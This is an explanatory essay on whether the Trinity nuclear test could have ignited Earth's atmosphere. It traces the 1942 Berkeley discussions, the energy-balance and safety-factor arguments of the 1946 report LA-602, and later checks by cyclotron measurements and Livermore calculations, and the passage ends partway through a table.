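# The atmospheric ignition calculation before the Trinity test as a case of hidden technological risk

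## How the question arose in 1942 and the physics needed to follow it

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first nuclear weapon, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Physicists of the American atomic bomb project had already studied whether such an explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere, and had concluded that it could not. The question arose in the summer of 1942, before the project had a laboratory at Los Alamos. The fullest surviving answer is a report that three of the physicists wrote in 1946. The feared event is usually called atmospheric ignition, although it has nothing to do with fire.

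Fire is a chemical reaction in which atoms of a fuel join atoms of oxygen. Their outer electrons rearrange, but their nuclei do not change. Burning one carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single particles). Reactions that change nuclei release millions of times more energy, so physicists measure it in millions of electronvolts, or MeV. Two nitrogen nuclei release up to 17.7 MeV when they fuse, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Nitrogen, which makes up nearly four fifths of the air, would have been the fuel if the atmosphere had ignited, and the reaction would not have needed oxygen.

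### The Berkeley meeting and the trip to Michigan

Early in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, asked J. Robert Oppenheimer of the University of California to find out whether a nuclear weapon was feasible. Oppenheimer gathered a handful of theorists at Berkeley that summer, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber. *The Berkeley summer study* (Seidel, 1992) dates the meeting to June, while *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) dates it to July.

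The weapon they had come to discuss works by fission. A neutron, a nuclear particle with no electric charge, strikes a heavy nucleus such as uranium-235 and splits it in two. This releases about 170 MeV and two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that a useful release of energy requires scaling up a single fission by more than 20 orders of magnitude. If every fission causes two more, the growth is exponential and reaches that scale in 67 generations.

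The theorists thought they had mostly solved the fission bomb problem. Serber remembered the mood as "that's all settled, let's talk about something interesting", and they turned to fusion, in which light nuclei merge into heavier ones and release energy, as they do in the sun. In 1941 Enrico Fermi had suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to ignite deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. Teller arrived at Berkeley with many schemes for a bomb based on this idea, and by Seidel's account Bethe refuted them one after another.

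In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe described how Teller moved from considering deuterium to considering the open air. Teller asked what would happen to the air around an exploding atomic bomb. He suggested that two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a great deal of energy. Popular retellings sometimes change the fuel. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), for example, has Teller worrying about hydrogen in air and water fusing into helium. Hydrogen did come into the discussion, but Wiescher and Langanke describe it as a second possibility, in which hydrogen from water vapour would fuse with nitrogen.

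The people at the meeting were far too optimistic about fusion. Oppenheimer wrote in his summary, dated 20 August 1942, that for the hydrogen bomb there was "one method that can be guaranteed to work". A working bomb took another ten years. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 they had thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite with an atomic bomb, and only later found out how difficult it was. Because deuterium seemed easy to ignite, it was reasonable to ask whether nitrogen might ignite too.

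Oppenheimer "got quite excited", in Bethe's words, and took the train to see Compton. Compton was his superior, which is reason enough, but Wiescher and Langanke give another: he was the leading expert on the scattering of light by electrons and on how very hot gas cools, and the answer depended on how fast heated air would lose its energy. Compton was on holiday at Otsego Lake in Michigan, and the two men talked there. In his memoir *Atomic Quest*, published in 1956, Compton recalled that they had agreed on the need for further experiments to confirm that no runaway would happen. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) has them deciding to press on with the bomb, for fear of a German one, while trying to put a size on the risk. (Compton's name later became attached to a specific figure, by way of a magazine article of 1959.)

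Nautilus also dates the visit to July 1943, a year too late, and has Oppenheimer leaving from Los Alamos. Bethe placed the visit in the middle of the Berkeley discussions, which Oppenheimer had written up by August 1942.

### What stands in the way of two nitrogen nuclei

While Oppenheimer was travelling, Bethe worked on the problem. He had to estimate whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react.

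Every nucleus carries a positive charge, one unit for each proton in it, and positive charges repel. The forces that bind nuclei together act only when two nuclei practically touch, so before they can fuse they have to overcome the repulsion. This hill of electrical energy is the Coulomb barrier. For nuclei with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ protons, a distance of $r$ femtometres apart (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre), its height in MeV is

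$$E \approx \frac{1.44\, Z_1 Z_2}{r}$$

Nitrogen has seven protons, and two nitrogen nuclei touch at roughly 8 femtometres, which gives a barrier of nearly 9 MeV. Deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, make the best fusion fuel. They have one proton each, and Chadwick and colleagues put the barrier between them at about 0.3 MeV, so the nitrogen barrier is some thirty times as high.

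Heat gives nuclei the energy to approach each other against their electrical repulsion. At the temperatures of a nuclear explosion, collisions strip the electrons off the atoms, and the air becomes a plasma, a gas of bare nuclei and loose electrons. Temperature measures how energetically these particles move, so physicists often quote it in energy units, where 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion kelvin. In a public article on the question, Bethe (1946) estimated that an atomic bomb of the time would heat the surrounding air or water to around a million degrees. That is a little under 0.0001 MeV, and the repulsion barrier is a hundred thousand times higher.

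The comparison makes a reaction look somewhat less likely than it is, for two reasons. In any hot gas, some nuclei move much faster than the average. Quantum mechanics also gives a nucleus with too little energy to go over the barrier a small chance of passing through it. The physicist George Gamow had worked out the theory of this effect, called tunnelling, without which the sun would not shine. But the chance drops steeply as the energy falls or the charges grow. Bethe gave an example in 1946. At the centre of a star, which he took to be at 20 million degrees, protons react with carbon so slowly that the sun would need several million years to use up its carbon. He estimated that this was too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least $10^{14}$. Yet the star is twenty times hotter than the air around the bomb, and a proton and a carbon nucleus repel each other far less than two nitrogen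 nuclei do.

Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross-section, the area that a target nucleus in effect presents to an incoming particle. The unit is the barn, $10^{-24}$ square centimetres. A cross-section changes with the energy of the collision and need not match the physical size of the nucleus. Nobody measured the cross-section for nitrogen on nitrogen until the 1950s, so in 1942 Bethe had to work from theory.

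Theorists could miss a large effect, as the project soon found with its own fuel. Physicists at Purdue University measured the reaction of deuterium with tritium in 1943 and got a very large cross-section. One of them remembered that Bethe did not believe it "for a time". Measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 then showed that at low energies this reaction was about a hundred times as likely as the one between two deuterium nuclei. The cause was a resonance, an energy at which the merging nuclei match a natural state of the combined nucleus. Chadwick and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted it before the measurements.

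Nitrogen might also have had a resonance that no one knew about. In his 1946 article, Bethe called an unknown resonance the greatest danger in estimates of this kind. He answered that even with a resonance of the greatest possible strength included in the calculation, the result still fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten. This is a much better reply than saying that no resonance was expected, because it holds even if there is one.

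### When a reaction keeps itself going

The physicists feared a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air, though a few fusions in the fireball would have been harmless. A reaction sustains itself when it creates the conditions it needs to continue. In a fission bomb, neutrons do this by carrying the reaction from nucleus to nucleus. Fusion in air would have to spread by heat. The energy from the first fusions would have to keep the gas hot enough for more fusions and also heat the cold air next to it. If the gas loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, the reaction dies out, however violently it began.

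Several scientists wrote to Bethe to ask why stars can sustain a nuclear reaction if air and water cannot. He answered that radiation escapes from the sun with great difficulty because the temperature changes very gradually from the centre to the surface. The sun therefore loses energy slowly, and even a feeble reaction can replace it. A bomb heats a small volume surrounded by cold matter, and radiation carries the energy away at once. The reaction could continue only if it released energy faster than it was lost, or if the bomb heated an enormous volume all at once. Bethe said that heating such a volume was many powers of ten beyond any bomb that anyone had contemplated.

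It is hard to tell how much of this Bethe had worked out in the summer of 1942. He told Horgan that he looked at whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "just incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus, he also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. He thought Teller changed his mind very quickly, as did Oppenheimer on returning from Michigan. Compton never saw the calculations, and Bethe believed this was why the idea went on "spooking" in Compton's mind.

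All of that comes from Bethe's recollections in interviews from 1982 and 1991, by which time he was thoroughly tired of the story. Other accounts treat the question as less settled. Seidel writes that Teller had raised a worry that did not entirely disappear until the Trinity test, even though Bethe had answered it on paper. Wiescher and Langanke add that the physicists could not rule out ignition without measured cross-sections.

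### The documents and their dates

| Date | Document or event | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1942 | Bethe's first estimates | His later recollections |
| About 1943 | Report by Konopinski and Teller | References to it; the text is unpublished |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test | |
| 15 March 1946 | Bethe's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Full text, public from the start |
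| April or August 1946 | LA-602, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller | Full text, secret until the 1970s |

Writers often misdate LA-602, the 1946 Los Alamos report in which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compare the energy that fusion would supply to hot air with the energy the air would lose. Nearly everyone who discusses the episode relies on this report. Hackaday and a forum post, *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, both date it to about six months before the test, and the post gives LA-602's title. Both credit Teller and Konopinski but leave out Marvin, so they may have confused the 1946 report with the unpublished one of about 1943, although six months before Trinity would be January 1945, which fits neither. A note in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* calls LA-602 the report Oppenheimer commissioned.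 Oppenheimer may well have asked for the wartime calculations, but he stepped down as director of Los Alamos in October 1945, months before this report existed.

So the full argument that survives, LA-602, was written up after the test, when the physicists already knew that the atmosphere had not ignited. Bethe insisted that the matter was clear before Trinity, and he remembered Konopinski writing "one or two very good papers" on the subject, which fits a wartime report and a postwar one. But the text of the earlier report is unpublished, so readers cannot check how closely the reasoning of 1943 matched that of 1946. Quoting LA-602 as the calculation the physicists had on the morning of the test is therefore a guess, though probably a reasonable one.

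Sources disagree on when LA-602 was issued and when it was declassified. IFPAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, lists it under April 1946, while citations that give an exact day give 14 August. August seems the safer choice, and both months are well after the test. Wiescher and Langanke give 1979 as the year of declassification, while Nautilus gives 1973. The difference matters because the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the alarm in the *Bulletin* in November 1975, and Bethe wrote in to call it nonsense. Unless the 1973 date is right, readers of that exchange could not look up the full calculation and had to take Bethe's word for it.

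The 1959 magazine article brought the story to a popular audience, and the film *Oppenheimer* brought it to a new one in 2023. Bostrom used it to introduce a class of technologies with a hidden risk, whose discoverers could devastate civilization without meaning to. He nicknamed this danger "surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. It is unclear whether igniting the atmosphere would have counted as an accident, since the bomb would have gone off exactly as its builders intended.

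## The energy balance that rules out ignition

In a public article in 1946, Bethe calculated that even at 20 million degrees, far hotter than a bomb would make its surroundings, the most likely reactions in water would release energy too slowly to sustain themselves, by a factor of at least $10^{26}$. An argument based on the temperature of existing bombs was enough for Trinity, but Teller wanted to build weapons a thousand times as powerful, and the argument would have to be repeated for those. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore asked whether air has an ignition point, a temperature above which fusion would supply energy faster than the hot air loses it. If it has none, no bomb could ignite the air, however hot the bomb is.

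They worked out both rates, per nitrogen nucleus, over a wide range of temperatures, and called the ratio between them the safety factor:

$$S = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain from fusion}}$$

As long as $S$ is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. They found that $S$ stays above 1 at every temperature, although it falls to a minimum of only about 1.6 near 10 MeV. They argued separately that no bomb then in prospect could heat enough air to anywhere near 10 MeV.

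### Why nitrogen was the fuel to fear

Fusion releases energy when the new nuclei hold together more tightly than the old ones. Nitrogen-14, which makes up nearly all natural nitrogen, has seven protons and seven neutrons, and nuclei with an odd number of each hold together rather loosely for their size. Oxygen, carbon and the noble gases are more stable, so fusing them releases less energy. Two oxygen nuclei release about 9.6 MeV when they turn into silicon and an alpha particle (a helium-4 nucleus). Oxygen nuclei also repel each other more strongly than nitrogen nuclei do.

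Because nitrogen nuclei break up easily, Wiescher and Langanke explain, a collision should mostly rearrange their protons and neutrons into a heavy fragment and a light one. There are several possible outcomes. Modern values for the masses of the nuclei give these energies:

| What two nitrogen-14 nuclei become | Energy released |
|---|---|
| Silicon-28 and a gamma ray | 27.2 MeV |
| Magnesium-24 and an alpha particle | 17.2 MeV |
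| Aluminium-27 and a proton | 15.6 MeV |
| Carbon-12 and oxygen-16 | 10.5 MeV |

The silicon reaction releases the most energy, but two nitrogen nuclei very rarely fuse into a single nucleus, and gamma rays would carry the energy away instead of heating the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every reaction releases as much energy as alpha emission, which they put at 17.7 MeV. The reaction that Teller had described at Berkeley, which produces carbon and oxygen, releases about three fifths of that.

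Hydrogen needed more care because, although dry air contains hardly any, an explosion over the sea could raise clouds of steam. A hydrogen nucleus, which is a single proton, also faces a much lower barrier when it approaches a nitrogen nucleus than another nitrogen nucleus does. The three physicists found only two reactions between protons and nitrogen that release enough energy to matter. One needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than 0.4 per cent of nitrogen. In the other, ordinary nitrogen absorbs the proton and becomes oxygen-15, releasing about 7 MeV, again mostly as gamma rays. The geometric cross-section of a proton on nitrogen, the area within which the two particles would touch, is about 1 barn. The physicists had already assumed a cross-section of 2 barns and a release of 17.7 MeV for each pair of nitrogen nuclei, so they judged that steam could not make the air more dangerous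 than they had assumed.

The products of one fusion might also strike more nitrogen while still moving fast, releasing more energy than a simple count of first collisions includes. Many of these products are protons, and the same limits apply to them. Measurements for neutrons and alpha particles showed widely spaced resonances in nitrogen, but even at the peaks the cross-section was only about an eighth of a barn, a sixteenth of what the physicists allowed for two nitrogen nuclei. Most of the other nuclear inputs to the calculation had no experimental basis.

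### How fast fusion could supply energy

The gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\, N \,\langle \sigma v \rangle\, Q$$

where $N$ is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about $4 \times 10^{19}$), $\sigma$ is the cross-section, $v$ is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and $Q$ is the energy from one reaction. The angle brackets stand for an average over all the collisions that occur at a given temperature. $N\langle\sigma v\rangle$ is then the number of reactions that a nucleus can expect each second, and the factor of one half is there because every reaction uses up two nuclei.

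Without a measurement of $\sigma$, the physicists used the geometric cross-section of two nitrogen nuclei, which is about 2 barns, and counted every touch as a reaction. In one version of the calculation they kept this value at all energies. That amounts to abolishing the Coulomb barrier, since even the slowest nuclei would then fuse whenever their paths crossed. The gain becomes

$$G \approx 0.42\,\sqrt{T}\ \text{MeV per microsecond}$$

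with the temperature $T$ in MeV. At 10 MeV, nitrogen nuclei approach each other at nearly 19,000 kilometres per second on average. Each would react about once in seven microseconds, and fusion would supply about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

In the other version, they included the barrier. Collisions with more energy than the barrier, a little under 9 MeV, kept the full cross-section of 2 barns. For slower collisions, they multiplied that by the chance of tunnelling through the barrier, taken from Gamow's theory. In fairly cool gas, the reaction rate then varies roughly as $e^{-48/T^{1/3}}$, so lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.1 MeV cuts the rate by a factor of about a billion. At 1 MeV, about two collisions in a thousand have enough energy to clear the barrier, while at 10 MeV nearly four in five do. The two versions therefore give very different results for cool air but nearly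 the same result at the temperatures where the danger is greatest.

### How fast hot air loses it

Fusion gives its energy to fast-moving nuclei, which share it through collisions. A nucleus transfers energy easily to another of similar mass but very poorly to an electron, which is about 25,000 times lighter than a nitrogen nucleus. The nuclei therefore reach a common temperature, while the electrons stay cooler.

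The electrons matter because they do the radiating. When an electron swings past a nucleus, the electrical pull deflects it, and it gives off some of its energy as an X-ray. This is bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is largely transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region. For electrons that move much more slowly than light, the loss for each nucleus with $Z$ protons goes as

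$$L \propto N Z^{3} \sqrt{T_e}$$

where $T_e$ is the temperature of the electrons. Two of the three powers of $Z$ come from the pull of the nucleus, and the third from the fact that each nucleus brings $Z$ electrons with it. For hydrogen $Z^3$ is 1, and for nitrogen it is 343. So nitrogen is a bad fuel twice over, since its charge holds the nuclei apart and also makes the gas radiate. *Don't Fear the Strangelet*, an essay of July 2026 that rebuilds the calculation, notes that the only fuels for which ignition remains possible, when the radiation can escape, contain deuterium.

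Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found the electron temperature, $T_e$, by balancing the energy electrons gain from the nuclei against the energy they radiate. For each temperature of the nuclei, they calculated the radiation loss at the one electron temperature where the two flows match. Cooler electrons gain more energy than they radiate and warm up to that temperature, and hotter ones cool down to it. Assuming a single temperature for nuclei and electrons would have made the problem easier, but it would have overstated the safety margin, because the electrons are cooler than the nuclei and cooler electrons radiate less.

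### Where the margin is thinnest

*Don't Fear the Strangelet* considers a simplified case in which the electrons are as hot as the nuclei and move slowly compared with light, and the cross-section is constant. Energy gain and loss then both grow as $\sqrt{T}$, so the safety factor, the ratio of loss to gain, is the same at every temperature. For pure nitrogen and a cross-section of 2 barns, it lies between 3 and 4. The density of the air also cancels out, so neither the height of the explosion nor compression by the blast would affect the ratio, as long as the radiation escapes.

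The real safety factor departs from this constant for three reasons. At low temperatures the Coulomb barrier prevents nearly all fusion, so the safety factor is very large. As the temperature rises, the barrier matters less, and the electrons' temperature falls further below that of the nuclei because faster electrons have less time to pick up energy from each nucleus they pass. Both effects lower the safety factor. At still higher temperatures the electrons approach the speed of light and radiate more strongly than the simple formula predicts, so the safety factor passes through a minimum and rises again.

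LA-602 puts that minimum at about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV. The abstract, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reprints, calls this "the only disquieting feature". The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan (2023) added to *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, thinks the physicists found the figure "a bit uncomfortably low given the uncertainties". (The curves they plotted also contain an error, though correcting it makes the air safer.)

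The safety factor of 1.6 is the ratio of energy loss to energy gain in air that is already at 116 billion kelvin, about a hundred thousand times as hot as Bethe's estimate for the air around an atomic bomb. It therefore does not mean that the world was within 60 per cent of burning. Even at that temperature the air would cool, because it would gain 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond and lose about 2.1. The net loss of 0.8 would use up the heat in a few tens of microseconds. As the temperature fell, the safety factor would rise and the reaction would fade faster.

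The safety factor is also inversely proportional to the cross-section, so nitrogen would need a cross-section of about 3.2 barns for gain to equal loss at the worst temperature. Nuclei would then have to react regularly without touching. An unknown resonance, Bethe's chief concern, could not easily raise the cross-section that far at these energies, because the assumed value of 2 barns is already what it would be if every touch caused a reaction. The safety factor also stays above 1 throughout the temperature range when the Coulomb barrier is left out, so the conclusion does not depend on a correct theory of tunnelling. I would put more weight on that result than on the exact value of the minimum safety factor.

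### Radiation that cannot get out

All of this assumes that the X-rays escape, but in a large enough fireball they do not. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the Trinity fireball was opaque and held its heat in. Bremsstrahlung cannot cool a region that traps it, so this case needs a different argument.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller dealt with it in a sentence. Trapped radiation has to reach the same temperature as the gas, and filling space with radiation at a very high temperature takes far more energy than fusion in air could provide. *Don't Fear the Strangelet* works this out. The energy of radiation in a given volume grows as the fourth power of the temperature, so the highest temperature that burning nitrogen could maintain follows from

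$$a T^4 = \tfrac{1}{2} N Q$$

where $a$ is the radiation constant. The right-hand side is the energy released if every nitrogen nucleus in the volume fuses. For ordinary air the answer is under 20 million kelvin. That is about as hot as the centre of the sun, but at this temperature the barrier suppresses nitrogen fusion by more than a hundred powers of ten. Air that loses its radiation cools too fast to burn, and air that keeps it can never get hot enough.

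### The volume a bomb would have to heat

The energy balance assumes that the hot air extends without limit. In a real explosion the hot region is finite, and fast particles escape and leave their energy in the surrounding cold air. To keep a reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a region large enough to stop most of the particles that fusion produces.

The distance alpha particles travel determines how much air the bomb would have to heat. When two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle, the alpha particle, being lighter, takes about 15 of the 17.7 MeV released. In ordinary air it would stop within about 20 centimetres, because it loses energy to slow electrons. In air at billions of degrees, the electrons move too fast to slow it much, so it loses its energy mainly to nuclei and travels farther. LA-602 gives the distance as about 57 metres, so the bomb would have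 to heat a sphere with at least that radius.

The energy needed is simple to work out:

1. A sphere with a radius of 57 metres has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres. It contains about $4 \times 10^{31}$ nuclei and $3 \times 10^{32}$ electrons.
2. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of $\tfrac{3}{2} \times 10 = 15$ MeV, which makes $6 \times 10^{32}$ MeV for all the nuclei. The electrons are cooler but more numerous, and they bring the total to roughly $7.5 \times 10^{32}$ MeV.
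3. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ nuclei. Fission of all of them releases nearly $5 \times 10^{26}$ MeV.
4. Dividing the total by the yield of one kilogram gives about 1.5 million kilograms.

About one kilogram of plutonium underwent fission in the Trinity bomb, so its energy would fall short by a factor of more than a million even if all of it went into the air of the sphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that at most 1 per cent could, because a fission bomb turns most of its energy into radiation. That raises the requirement to about 150 million kilograms.

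This argument does not depend on the cross-section of nitrogen, so a mistake about fusion rates would not affect it. It is overwhelming for fission bombs but weaker for hydrogen bombs, as the three physicists acknowledged. Deuterium nuclei carry only one charge, so burning deuterium radiates little, and the limit of 1 per cent need not apply. The energy in the worked example equals nearly 30,000 megatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961, released 50 megatons, so it fell short by a factor of almost six hundred instead of many millions.

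The physicists also considered a less favourable case, in which nitrogen fused only into carbon and oxygen and there were no alpha particles to contain. Carbon and oxygen nuclei carry more charge and stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of about 7 metres might be enough to contain them. Its volume is about 540 times smaller than that of the sphere needed for alpha particles, and the energy needed to heat it to 10 MeV drops to around 50 megatons. The Tsar Bomba had about that yield, but it weighed about 27 tonnes and the air in such a sphere weighs less than two, so nearly all of the heat would have had to move from the bomb debris into a much smaller mass of air. The energy balance is also more favourable in this case because the reaction releases 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7.

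### Why a larger fireball would lose more

A bomb big enough to overcome the problem of volume would lose energy in another way. Compton had shown how X-rays lose energy when they bounce off electrons. If the electrons are very hot, the X-rays tend to gain energy from them instead, which physicists call the inverse Compton effect. This hardly matters in a small fireball, because most X-rays escape without hitting an electron. In air of normal density, they travel about 40 metres between collisions, and the more energetic ones travel further.

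That distance is similar to the 57 metres that alpha particles need. So once the hot region is large enough to hold its alpha particles, many of its X-rays strike electrons on the way out and carry off extra energy. The electrons cool, draw more heat from the nuclei, and slow the fusion. The abstract of LA-602 relies on this effect for its strongest statement, that a chain reaction in air is "impossible" even with bombs of the required size.

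Konopinski, Marvin and Teller then considered what would happen if a reaction somehow started. It would spread outwards as a shell of burning air, and after a while any part of the shell would resemble a flat wave. They estimated that Compton losses would become important once the wave had travelled about a hundred metres, a very short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. They acknowledged that their numbers might be somewhat wrong, but held that a wave of this simple shape must eventually go out.

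### What exaggerating the danger could not cover

Because so much about the processes was uncertain, LA-602 adopts a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" at every questionable point. It gives every reaction the energy of alpha emission, counts every contact between nuclei as a fusion, and in the main comparison assumes that the products deposit all their energy where they form. It also omits effects that would probably have worked against ignition but could not be calculated with confidence. For example, the comparison of rates ignores expansion, although a 57-metre sphere of air at 10 MeV would begin to fly apart in about five microseconds, less than the average time to fusion.

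With this policy, the physicists needed only a value that the true cross-section could not plausibly exceed, so they could reach a firm conclusion about a reaction nobody had measured. But the policy works only for quantities that appear in the calculation, so it cannot account for a process that nobody has thought of.

They acknowledged this at the end. Their argument about the spreading wave held for a simple flat one, and they saw a "distant probability" (many retellings print "possibility") that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. The physicist Adrian Kent, who examines the case in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, quotes the caveat and still considers that the analysis "fairly definitively refuted" the danger. That seems right, because a more complicated wave would still have to get its energy from the same nuclei and lose it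 through the same electrons, and the caveat describes no way around that.

They also warned, though this gets less attention, that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air. The warning was reasonable, because fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres of an explosion would release about 1.5 million megatons, and even a thousandth of that would be thirty times the yield of the Tsar Bomba. Showing that the whole atmosphere cannot burn therefore doesn't show that a fusion reaction in air would be harmless. The argument about the spreading wave rules out only the burning of the whole atmosphere, while the energy balance also rules out the smaller catastrophe, since it implies that the reaction cannot sustain itself even locally.

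Nuclear explosions did change atmospheric nitrogen in one way that LA-602 does not consider. Their neutrons turned some of it into radioactive carbon-14, and Wiescher and Langanke report that weapons tests had doubled the proportion of that isotope in the air by the 1960s. This process could never have ignited the atmosphere, because each reaction releases only about 0.6 MeV and uses up the neutron that caused it.

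The last sentences of LA-602 are more cautious than its abstract. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But the argument was complex and had no satisfactory basis in experiment, and they called further work "highly desirable".

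## Checks on the calculation since 1946

The further work that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked for began in 1950. On 31 January of that year President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. The three physicists had admitted that their argument about the volume of air a bomb must heat was weaker for such a weapon. The conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere therefore depended more on the energy balance, which used a cross-section for nitrogen that nobody had measured.

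### Measuring nitrogen at Oak Ridge

The measurement needed a beam of fast nitrogen nuclei. Two nitrogen nuclei have to approach each other with nearly 9 MeV to overcome the Coulomb barrier. When a moving nucleus hits one at rest, half of its energy carries the pair forward, so the beam has to reach about 17 MeV. In a cyclotron, a magnet bends ions (atoms missing some of their electrons) into a widening spiral while an electric field speeds them up at every half turn. For a given magnet, the final energy is proportional to the square of the ion's charge, so nitrogen that has lost three electrons reaches nine times the energy of nitrogen that has lost one.

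An official history by Y-12, the Oak Ridge, Tennessee, plant that separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, credits the work to Alexander Zucker, who arrived in August 1950 as a young PhD. He and Royce Jones had a source of triply charged nitrogen running by November. A 63-inch cyclotron followed in 1951, inside the magnet of an old uranium separator. It took about nine months to design and build. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then measured the cross-section and concluded that it was too small to make ignition a credible threat.

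In Y-12's account, Zucker knew that the safety of the planet depended on the answer. But according to Wiescher and Langanke, Zucker recalled that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were wanted. They may have guessed. If they did not know, the result is slightly more trustworthy, because they would not have known which answer was reassuring. The cyclotron almost certainly did not run before early 1952, so every bomb until then, including Trinity, was detonated without this measurement.

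Later experiments indicated that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 assumed. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975), the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, cited measurements from the year before in which the cross-section fell as energy fell, much as Gamow's theory of tunnelling predicts. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, an essay of August 2026, cites a 1976 experiment to support its statement that the cross-section probably never exceeds 1 barn, half the value assumed in 1946. The safety factor is inversely proportional to the cross-section, so its minimum would rise from 1.6 to about 3.2.

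The experiments Batzel cited covered energies near the top of the barrier. At a temperature of 10 MeV, many collisions exceed those energies, and for them *Don't Fear the Strangelet* relies on measurements of nuclei of similar size, whose cross-sections also peak at around 1 barn. Collisions in a real fireball have much lower energies. Fusion is so rare at those energies that physicists have to rely on the theory of tunnelling, and an unknown resonance could in principle exist there. For that case, they still depend on Bethe's 1946 argument that even the strongest possible resonance would fall far short of igniting the atmosphere.

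The Oak Ridge accelerator also let scientists measure the fusion of oxygen with oxygen. The United States had begun to explode bombs under water, which is denser than air and contains far more hydrogen. Wiescher and Langanke report that scientists even considered whether oxygen nuclei might fuse in the sea.

### What the weapons tests could show

A real explosion includes every process that nature allows, even those no physicist has thought of, and no calculation can do that. The drawback is that testing whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere means risking that it will.

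Wiescher and Langanke write that ignition remained a concern throughout the test programme, as yields grew from Trinity's 20 kilotons to 20 megatons for hydrogen bombs. In their view, the 50-megaton Soviet test of 1961 showed clearly that bombs had not reached the conditions for ignition. *Don't Fear the Strangelet* counts more than two thousand nuclear explosions since Trinity, none of which ignited the air.

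These tests provide little evidence about the energy balance, however. The bombs heated the air to a few million degrees, while the safety factor reaches its minimum at more than 100 billion degrees. Even if the true minimum had been 0.5 instead of 1.6, every test would probably have ended the same way, because none heated a large enough volume of air to anywhere near that temperature. The tests did confirm the other half of the argument, that bombs of up to 50 megatons do not heat enough air to a high enough temperature. The thousands of smaller explosions add almost no further evidence, since the largest was the most demanding test.

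Wiescher and Langanke also say that larger yields reduced the estimated safety margin. This is true of the energy margin, because a bigger bomb comes closer to heating the necessary volume of air. But the safety factor in LA-602 is a property of hot air and does not depend on the bomb.

### Dudley's warning and the Livermore calculations

In "The Ultimate Catastrophe", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975, H. C. Dudley warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the atmosphere. He wanted someone to repeat the calculation on a modern computer. Bethe, who had first written about the question in the *Bulletin* thirty years earlier, replied there in 1976 and again dismissed the danger.

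Much of Dudley's physics was eccentric, but the request for a new calculation was reasonable, and Livermore met it within weeks. An official at the Energy Research and Development Administration, the agency then responsible for American nuclear weapons, had asked the laboratory about Dudley's article. Batzel answered by letter on 23 December 1975. He declined to clear up what he called Dudley's confusion over variable half-lives and "aether energy", among other things.

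In the letter, Batzel also listed LA-602 as declassified on 2 February 1973, so Dudley's readers could in principle have looked up the original argument. He gave the same declassification date for a review of atmospheric ignition that the physicist Gregory Breit had prepared for an Oak Ridge conference in 1952. According to Batzel, all the earlier studies had reached the same conclusion.

Livermore modelled one explosion in the air and one deep in the sea, and exaggerated the danger in both:

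| | Air | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the explosion | 375 megatons, in a small fraction of a microsecond | 500 megatons, from a source with no mass |
| Main exaggeration | Nitrogen cross-section five times the geometric value above the barrier, and 1 barn far below it | More than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium |
| Energy added by fusion | Less than 2.5 per cent | 0.006 per cent |

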